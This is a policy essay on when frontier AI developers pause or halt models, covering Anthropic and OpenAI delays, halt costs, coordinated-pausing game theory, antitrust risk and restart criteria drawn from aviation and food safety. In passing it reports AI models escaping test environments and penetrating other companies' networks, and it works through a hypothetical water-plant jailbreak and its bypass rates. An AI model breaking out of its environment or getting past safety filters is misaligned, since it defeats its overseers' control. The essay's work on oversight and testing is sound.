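A few days before OpenAI announced its August pauses, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed two delays of its own, long after they had occurred, so the public could not question either at the time.

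The company was much more open about its next delay. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. The delay is at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the next model to meet a higher standard of security and alignment than the company could then guarantee, and he said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

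Smaller research runs continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, but he did not name a test for what would count as enough.

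Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the new model for research on making later models more capable, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. The wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for legislation.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to delay pretraining in November. Dropping the old pledge did not stop the company from being cautious, but starting on time would not have broken a promise. The METR researchers working inside Anthropic might notice if a large training run began early, but nobody has publicly confirmed that no such run has.

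### A judge in its own case

The events of 2026 are better evidence for voluntary pauses than many sceptics would have expected. OpenAI gave up a model it had already spent money training, withheld another, and stopped its most important research for 11 days, which it said hurt its competitive position. No law required any of this, and President Trump was telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Mint reported. The September pause is particularly convincing because OpenAI itself disclosed the escape. It also used the pause to run tests that found ways out nobody had known about, when it could have chosen an easier test if it had only wanted good publicity.

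However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure because the Hugging Face attack had already made it a target for legislators and state attorneys general. Its conduct that autumn is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will do without outside scrutiny. Developers also decide which near misses become public. Outsiders know about the pauses that companies announced, but not about the occasions when staff wanted one and managers refused.

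Companies also reacted differently to similar events. By late September, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta were known to have penetrated other companies' systems during tests, according to The Korea Times. Those incidents may have been less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But each company judged the seriousness of its own incident, and in August only OpenAI concluded that it had to stop.

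The better-documented pauses were fairly easy to end. Engineers can close a gap in a network, and testers can check the fix by trying to get through it again. OpenAI expects it may have to "hit pause" again as new risks emerge, and the next problem may be a model whose motives nobody can establish. That pause could last months, and no patch would justify ending it. The large run that OpenAI held back in August came closest to this situation. An account of what OpenAI learned from the smaller models, and who decided it was enough, would be better evidence about voluntary restraint than another 11-day pause.

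## The pressure to resume, and whether rivals can be made to wait

OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days. A halt that lasts for months is harder to maintain, because lost sales accumulate, customers find other suppliers and competitors catch up, while nobody can point to the disaster that the halt may have prevented.

### What a halted model costs

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the sums involved. The company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The calculations below round this to $17 billion and use 75 days, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They assume that the halted model earned 30% of the revenue, an invented share, and that its customers buy nothing else from Anthropic in the meantime.

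| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per day | $17 billion ÷ 92 days | About $185 million |
| Revenue lost per day of the halt | 30% of $185 million | About $55 million |
| Revenue lost in a 75-day halt | 75 × $55.4 million | About $4.2 billion |
| A $1 million fine | $1 million ÷ $128,000 of revenue per minute | About 8 minutes of revenue |
| A fine of 3% of annual turnover, if revenue is steady | 3% of 365 days | About 11 days of revenue |

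The true loss could be smaller, since some customers would switch to an older Anthropic model and the company could use the idle chips for other work. It could also be larger if customers switched permanently to a competitor. The June suspension is a poor guide to either effect. Fable 5 had been on sale only three days, so few businesses depended on it, and Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter.

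California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is little to a company losing $55 million a day. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of annual turnover for refusing a request to withdraw a general-purpose model. Three percent of a year's revenue is eleven days' worth, a serious sum, but the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, and Anthropic has grown very fast. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Three percent of that is $138 million, or about 18 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

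Even the AI Kill Switch Act's proposed penalty of $20 million a day is well below the $55 million a day the model would bring in, so a developer that thought only about fines might keep selling. But a developer that defied an order would also risk lawsuits and the loss of its customers' trust, and in June Lutnick threatened criminal penalties.

### Bills, customers and shareholders

A halt cuts revenue at once, but the developer must still pay most of its bills. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That is roughly $190 million a day, slightly more than the company's daily revenue. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. One supplier is a competitor, SpaceXAI, which will receive about $3.1 billion a month once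 it delivers all the agreed capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company had warned investors that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and raise the risk of default. But Anthropic could afford a 75-day halt, because at the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than 30 times the $4.2 billion in the table. A smaller developer with similar contracts and little cash might have to choose between resuming and going bankrupt.

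Customers also have more to lose each year. By the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous 12 months, compared with about 950 a year earlier, Financial Express reported. About 250 had spent at least $10 million. Each of those 250 can probably reach a senior manager, and can describe exactly what the halt is costing. The people the halt protects usually don't know they are in danger, so nobody calls the company on their behalf.

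Shareholders are a newer source of pressure. Before going public in November, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that another government suspension could do "significant reputational harm" whatever its outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Even so, Anthropic unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model five weeks after the filing and less than two weeks after the share sale. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the whole industry did, which was too pessimistic, at least about a short delay.

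### The race with China

A government that sees AI as a race has its own reasons to keep a halt short. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that some guardrails were needed but did not want the country to lose its edge over China. Later that month, during OpenAI's pause, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot", Mint reported.

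If the lead is that large, the United States could halt for a few weeks and still be ahead. If only one American developer stopped, the others would keep working, so the country would lose much less time than the halted company. Rivalry with China is a reasonable objection to a long slowdown of the whole American industry, but a weak objection to holding back a single model until its developer has repaired it.

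The fear of falling behind can still distort an official's judgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. The three liken this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

The Trump administration has not opposed every halt, and it imposed one itself in June. Some of its officials want stronger safety measures, while others fear that regulation would stifle innovation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. David Sacks told developers in September that he would support them if they slowed down because their unreleased models scared them, and that they didn't need anyone's permission. He also pointed out that they face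 massive product liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That liability gives developers a commercial reason to keep a dangerous model offline, and unlike state fines, which are capped, it grows with the harm the model could do.

### How a decision gives way

Pressure rarely leads anyone to decide openly to ignore the danger. Suppose the developer of the water-plant model withdraws it and promises to bring it back only after two specialists have tried for nine days to get past a new filter and failed.

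On day 12 the filter blocks all 60 of the auditor's original attempts, and a manager suggests this should be enough. On day 20 the specialists find a variation that works in 6 attempts out of 60. The company compares this 10% with the earlier 80% and calls the repair a success, although an attacker with ten tries still has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The company has loosened its criterion without admitting it.

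On day 30 the company restores access for water utilities, which need the model to protect their equipment. It then adds its largest customers and, a week later, their contractors. Each exception is sensible, but nobody has decided whether it is safe for several thousand people to use the model. Exceptions can also multiply when no halt is in place, as they did when Anthropic added to its list of approved Mythos users.

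By day 45 the company is asking the auditor to prove that somebody would really attack a water plant this way. When the halt began, the company had to show that the model was safe, but now the auditor has to show that it is dangerous, with no better evidence than it had on the first day.

A change in the criteria can also be a correction. The reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass would have kept Fable 5 offline forever, so officials were right to drop it. One way to tell a correction from giving in to pressure is to ask what the decision-makers have learned since they set the condition. The change may be justified if they can name a new test result or a mistake in the original condition. If only the cost of the halt has changed, they should admit that they are accepting more risk to save money.

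### When resuming is right

The people pressing to resume may be right. If METR's inflated estimate for GPT-5.4 had caused a halt, the halt should have ended as soon as reviewers found the shortcuts that inflated it. If Anthropic was right that the bypass that prompted the June order gave attackers nothing new, each further day of the suspension did damage without protecting anyone.

A halt can also hurt defenders more than attackers. The network defenders who used Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks in June, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. Even a real flaw can therefore be a poor reason to take a model away from people who use it for defence.

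Safety researchers may need the halted model too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not meaningfully deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying them to understand dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine of insight". A halt that keeps researchers from studying these models wastes much of the time it gains.

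Delay also postpones whatever good the model would have done. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This is a reason to keep halts as short as the repair allows, but only for models that would speed up the search for cures.

A rough calculation shows when a halt is worth its cost. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage would be $200 billion and the halt costs $4.2 billion, the halt pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the disaster by 2.1 percentage points. A developer that expects to pay only a tenth of the damage would need a reduction of 21 points to break even, which is the main reason not to leave the decision to the developer's own financial calculations. These figures are only an illustration, because they count lost revenue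 as the whole cost of halting and ignore any deaths that halting or continuing might cause.

### When each developer waits only if the other does

A developer that wants to wait still has to consider its competitors. Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and an auditor has found the same flaw in both their newest models. Each can wait until the flaw is repaired or resume immediately.

Two developers compete for a market worth 100. If both resume or both wait, each gets 50, but a developer that resumes alone gets 80 and leaves 20 for the other. Resuming also risks a disaster that would cost each of them 240, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is 15% if one resumes, 25% if both do, and zero if both wait. A developer that resumes alone can therefore expect 80 minus 15% of 240, which is 44.

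| | B waits | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A −16, B 44 |
| **A resumes** | A 44, B −16 | A −10, B −10 |

If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting, because 50 is more than 44. If A expects B to resume, A does better by resuming, because −10 is better than −16. Each developer waits only if it believes the other will, and if that belief fails, both end up far worse off. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait, so even an imperfect way of checking on B could be enough to persuade A to wait.

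The result depends on how much each developer would lose in the disaster. If each would lose less than 200, each would do better by resuming, whatever the other did. If each would lose more than 300, waiting would always be better and they wouldn't need an agreement. If each would lose only 100, a developer that resumed would gain 15 when the other waited and 20 when the other also resumed, so a penalty above 20 would make waiting the better choice in both cases, but a fine equal to eight minutes of revenue would be too small.

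*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed game between two states, which can race towards superintelligence or pause. It uses the name "Trust" for the situation shown in the table. It also describes situations in which both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it. In the model, racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. Pausing becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. As *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out, Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins describes the largest possible advantage.

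*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race between two companies using less hopeful numbers. Unsafe development earns 2.4 points per round if the competitor is careful and 2.0 if it isn't, while careful development earns 1.0 and 0.6 in the same two cases. A company therefore scores higher in every round by cutting corners. Only the winner may suffer a setback, and only at the end of the race. In the table above, by contrast, a disaster hurts both developers, which gives each a reason to want the other to be careful and to be careful in return. Whether rivals can maintain a pause depends heavily on which of these descriptions their executives believe.

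Getting every company to wait is harder when there are more of them. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is 59%.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told so that they can pause related work too. The developers then study the danger, put precautions in place and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

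Alaga and Schuett described four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause together. They could all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require them to test and pause.

So far, any pauses by developers have been voluntary. OpenAI halted some of its research after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause as long as its own safeguards held. The clauses about rivals in developers' safety frameworks even work against pausing.

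The version with a shared auditor would be the easiest to verify, because one organisation would see what every member was doing. The auditor would need access to internal models and training runs at each company, and the members would have to agree on the tests and the required response before anyone failed. They would also have to define "related work", which is difficult. The gap in OpenAI's network that its model found in September gave other developers a good reason to inspect their own networks, but not necessarily to stop training. For the water-plant jailbreak, the best rule would be for each developer to try it on its own model within a day or two and restrict the model only if the jailbreak worked.

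### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In early June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September it had 1,293 signatures, according to Perez, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg.

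The letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which closely matches the situation in the payoff table. This is good evidence that people in a position to know feel the pressure. But the signatories asked governments to act and did not commit their employers to anything, so they made no promise that outsiders could verify. An international halt would need the tools they want governments to support, and some of the hardware checks still lack a working prototype.

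Amodei's proposal in his September essay is more specific and has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

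The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. The first step has made the most progress, with METR's researchers inside Anthropic and four evaluators at OpenAI. Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei writes that this pacing does not mean halting training. The plan does not specify what a company must stop after an adverse finding.

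Embedded evaluators could still make a joint pause verifiable. For competitors to rely on them, the evaluators would have to be free to tell outsiders whether the company had stopped, without its approval. METR needed that approval when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals need much less than a full report; someone who can see all the company's computing jobs could simply report "stopped" or "not stopped" each day. That would reveal few secrets and give each developer a reason to keep waiting.

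Limits on the rate of progress would be much harder to check. Amodei cites SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that began in 1969, as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The article offers a better model in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Evaluators inside a data centre could see more than a satellite, but they would still need an agreed way to measure the speed of improvement, and companies could design their research to score well on it.

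Critics also ask who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and does not think its chief executive should set the pace for everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply. This objection is strong against a limit that freezes every company in place, because that would protect the leaders, but weaker against a halt that applies only to models that have failed a test, since the most advanced developers will usually be the first to build one with dangerous abilities.

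### The antitrust lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is Amodei's essay and the supportive replies from the other three companies' leaders on the day it appeared, and they say the coordination began with the July letter.

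The plaintiffs object to an agreement among competitors to slow down, who may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company that slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation. A developer may therefore wait, but it takes a legal risk if it secures a competitor's promise to wait as well.

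The subscribers have a useful precedent in their suit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. An essay and three approving replies would be weak proof unless the companies also agreed on what each would hold back.

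Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it took no part in them. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

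Altman and Amodei can both be right, because they may have different conversations in mind. Developers can probably warn one another about the water-plant jailbreak without an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. An agreement not to release a stronger model until March is much riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

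A waiver from the administration might not be enough for the second kind. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private subscribers could still sue. Reliable protection would require a statute. Congress could limit the exemption to halts that follow an adverse finding, require the companies to keep records of their talks and give officials access to them, and let the exemption expire after a year or two. Outsiders could then check whether the companies had discussed only safety or also prices and customers.

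A legal duty to halt would avoid most of the difficulty, because competitors that obey the same rule wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. Amodei thinks regulation is the most effective method, since it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

### The Paris Call and the talks with China

Companies and governments have taken a smaller step in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

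The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that one of them had broken its commitments. A company can decide that a test is not appropriate or that an incident is not serious. The European Commission already receives reports from developers, but its staff still learned of some escapes from the press. To make the alerts verifiable, the signatories would have to define a serious incident, set a reporting deadline in hours, and give an independent body enough access to find incidents that a company had left out, though even then an alert would not oblige anyone to stop.

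In late September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping also agreed to share information about AI risks and to coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, Mint reported. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says the Chinese newspaper Global Times had described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down but also to keep chips away from China and widen its lead.

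Neither government could easily verify that the other had stopped a training run. They could more easily check whether production of new advanced chips had stopped, because only a few dozen very large factories make them. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could verify this independently. Halting chip production would slow later progress, but it would not stop a dangerous model that already runs on existing chips.

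Sharing information could help even without a verified halt. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the more a state fears a loss of control, the more willing it is to pause. A detailed account of the Hugging Face attack might therefore influence Beijing more than an American promise to slow down. But Chinese officials may suspect that the Americans are exaggerating the danger to hold them back. The evidence would be more convincing if Chinese researchers could run the same tests on their own models and see similar behaviour.

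## Deciding when to restart

None of the AI laws that Perez surveyed fully sets out when a halted system may resume. Aviation, food safety and virology have more experience with this decision, and three American halts ended in quite different ways.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Abbott's infant-formula plant | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Flights by US airlines or in US airspace | Production of powdered formula | New federal funding for certain virus experiments |
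| Start of the halt | March 13, 2019 | February 2022 | October 17, 2014 |
| Restart | November 18, 2020 | Early June 2022 for special formulas, later for the rest | December 19, 2017 |
| Length | 20 months | Under four months for special formulas | 38 months |
| Who decided | The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under terms approved by a court | The health department (HHS) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds the research |
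| Main condition | An approved redesign, repairs to each aircraft and new pilot training | An expert's report, then the FDA's written agreement for ordinary formula | A new policy for reviewing risky projects |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS had forced the aircraft's nose down. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX through an emergency order with no end date. According to the Federal Register's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the law required the agency to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately and to give that proceeding priority where practicable.

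The conditions for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service developed as investigators learned what was wrong. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists the steps. The agency and several review panels identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes, and Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight computers at once. The FAA tested how the new software handled failures, tried it with crews from four airlines, audited how Boeing had written the code, and flew the redesigned aircraft. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new pilot training, and the public could comment on both the design and the training. In September 2020, FAA head Steve Dickson took the training and flew the plane himself for two hours.

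The FAA had approved the original design in 2017, so it was partly judging its own mistake. For that reason, it also asked a board of experts who had not worked on that approval to review Boeing's changes.

Dickson's order of November 2020 let US airlines return each 737 MAX to service only after they had modified it and trained their pilots. The FAA also inspected every newly built 737 MAX itself before certifying it, a job Boeing had previously done on the agency's behalf.

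Boeing had hoped for approval of its software by mid-December 2019. Southwest Airlines said the grounding had already cut its operating income by $830 million that year. On December 12, FAA chief Dickson called in Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The FAA considered Boeing's schedule unrealistic and worried that some of its public statements seemed designed to hurry the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019). The FAA did not approve the software for another 11 months.

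The delay was worthwhile. In January 2020 both flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update, although the same software had started correctly in simulators. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes this fault and several others found during the grounding. Wires ran too close together in about 12 places, and the FAA rejected Boeing's request to leave them as they were. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. Approval in December 2019 would have come before most of these discoveries.

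The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020) found that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the retest, an FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails.

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The 2020 redesign could not have prevented this because the fault arose in manufacturing. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after extensive reviews of the production lines.

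### Abbott's formula plant

In February 2022 the FDA found *Cronobacter sakazakii*, a bacterium that can kill infants, in Abbott's formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. Abbott recalled its products, production stopped, and a national shortage of formula grew worse.

On May 16 the Justice Department (2022) sued Abbott and filed a settlement that the company had already accepted. The department gave the shortage as a reason for reopening the plant. Such settlements, called consent decrees, usually keep a plant shut until an independent expert finds that it fully complies with the law and the FDA accepts that finding, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's review *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (2020).

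The Justice Department's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) let Abbott first make special formulas for the babies who most needed them, those with metabolic disorders or other unusual medical needs. Before making these, Abbott had to clean, dry and test the equipment and send the FDA an expert's report, but the decree did not require the agency's written agreement. Abbott could not make ordinary formula until the expert had inspected the whole plant and certified that Abbott had corrected every listed fault, and the FDA had agreed in writing to the plans for hygiene, testing and staff training.

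Abbott also had to test samples from the beginning, middle and end of each lot of ordinary formula. If any product sample contained *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella*, the company had to stop production by the end of the current batch, report the result within 24 hours, find the source and wait for written permission to resume. An auditor would inspect the plant within six months of its fully reopening, then every six months for a year and annually for three more years. The auditor would send each report to Abbott and the FDA at the same time. Abbott could ask the court to end the decree only after five years of compliance.

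The financial penalties were weak, at $30,000 a day and no more than $5 million a year. The FDA's power to stop production again was a much stronger threat.

Nutrition Insight's *FDA greenlights Abbott Nutrition to resume baby formula production* (2022) reported that Abbott had restarted production by June 6. A storm flooded part of the plant later that month, and production stopped again until July. Abbott (2022) had warned that formula would take six to eight weeks to reach shops after a restart. Starting the repairs earlier would therefore have helped parents more than making the test at the end slightly easier.

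### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for any that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

Pressure to restart led to exceptions. The pause initially applied to 21 projects, and the NIH let ten of them continue before the policy was ready, according to Francis Collins, its director at the time. Some of these exceptions may have been sensible, since research on MERS could also help develop treatments.

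The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the restart of funding on the day HHS issued its review policy. Under the policy, experts from several fields would review each risky project at department level before the NIH decided whether to fund it. The policy applied to any enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death, so it covered more organisms than the pause had.

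HHS reported that three projects had gone through the new review, including two that the pause had stopped. It is unclear from that number alone whether few researchers proposed such experiments or NIH staff referred too few of them. Some experts objected that the policy left open how to publish dangerous results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy.

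The researchers could do almost nothing to end the first pause. Boeing could fix its software and Abbott could clean its plant, but even a laboratory with excellent safety practices had to wait for officials to write a policy. Waiting for a policy is a poor condition for restarting a single AI model, though it may suit a type of research that nobody yet knows how to judge.

### Conditions and deadlines

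Writing restart conditions before a halt makes it easier to keep them strict, because nobody yet knows how much they will cost or whose product they will affect. The developer also knows from the first day what it has to show. But nobody can foresee every fault. In March 2019, for example, the FAA could not have ordered Boeing to move wires that it didn't yet know were too close together. Conditions written after a halt fit the problem better, but the people writing them are already under pressure to be lenient.

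A regulator can get most of both advantages by setting some restart conditions before any halt and the rest afterwards. Beforehand, it can settle who decides, who retests, what failure rate is acceptable and how many retests the developer may have. It can specify the repair once engineers understand the cause. Any later change to the conditions should need a written reason based on new evidence. Under this rule, the FAA could still have added the wiring repair.

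A halt that lapses on a fixed date protects the developer from an agency that has weak evidence or never decides the case. However, it also gives the developer a reason to stall, because the halt will end anyway. A halt that lasts until someone lifts it removes that incentive, but it lets an agency keep a safe product off the market by doing nothing.

A 14-day limit suits an emergency order, but once the regulator has confirmed the finding, the halt should continue until the regulator lifts it. The regulator should have a deadline for answering the developer's request to restart. Abbott's decree worked similarly. After a contaminated sample, the FDA had 15 business days to answer a request to resume, or 30 if it needed more time, and had to explain a refusal. Abbott could not treat silence as permission. But the decree gave Abbott no remedy if the FDA missed its deadline, so an AI order should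 let the developer ask a judge to compel an answer.

### Who decides and who retests

The developer knows its system best and can decide fastest when to restart it, as OpenAI did when it ended its own pauses. But it also loses money every day it waits. An auditor understands the finding, but should not have to weigh a safety risk against the harm a shutdown can cause, such as a shortage of baby formula or hospitals losing a model they depend on. Elected governments and the agencies they oversee have a better claim to make that judgement, though they are open to political pressure and may be defending their own earlier approval. Judges are more independent, but slower and rarely expert in the technology.

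The auditor should probably report whether the developer has met each condition, and a named public official should decide whether the system can restart. An official who overrules the auditor should have to publish the reasons. Where there is no regulator, a committee of the developer's board could decide instead, which would at least separate the decision from the managers responsible for sales.

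The original auditor can repeat the attack exactly in the retest and knows how the old system behaved, but will tend to look in the same places. A new team will try other ideas but needs time to learn the system, so it makes sense to use both. If a halted model would otherwise earn $55 million a day, a $600,000 second audit costs about as much as 16 minutes of the halt.

The developer's engineers may have to explain the system to the testers, but they should leave before the test begins. DW reported that Boeing influenced the FAA's test pilots while company officials were present.

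### Staged returns and new halts

A full return immediately ends the harm the pause causes customers, and it avoids giving favoured companies the product before their competitors. A staged return limits the damage if the repair fails, and it can help the people with the greatest need first, as Abbott's special formulas did. The US government also used a staged return when it gave approved organisations access to Mythos 5 again before the public got Fable 5 back.

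A stage can pass without incidents and still provide little evidence. In the water-plant case, if only water-utility engineers can use the repaired model, probably none of them will attack it, so a month without incidents would provide almost no evidence about the filter.

The FAA used a better method when it returned some of Boeing's certification powers. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency certified new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and it returned full responsibility to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). An AI regulator could similarly have outside reviewers and the developer's staff check flagged conversations in alternating weeks. If the outside reviewers kept finding more failures than the staff did, the developer would not be ready for the next stage.

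A restart also needs a rule for stopping again. With an automatic trigger, like Abbott's contaminated sample, nobody has to argue about whether to stop after a problem appears. But a false alarm can set it off, and a company that fears the trigger may look for fewer problems. The decree reduced the risk of Abbott looking for fewer problems by specifying which samples it had to test. For AI, a confirmed bypass could restore the restriction automatically, while an unconfirmed report could start a 24-hour check.

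### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a repaired model fails in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a run with no failures, testers can calculate the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. They solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n* for large *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

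| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If the auditor repeated the 60 original water-plant attempts and all of them failed, a determined attacker might still get through. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even that rate may be too high when the possible harm is a poisoned town.

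A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers who want to allow one failure need about 4,700 attempts to support the same claim. They have to choose this plan before they start, because extending a 3,000-attempt test only after the model fails gives it a second chance to pass.

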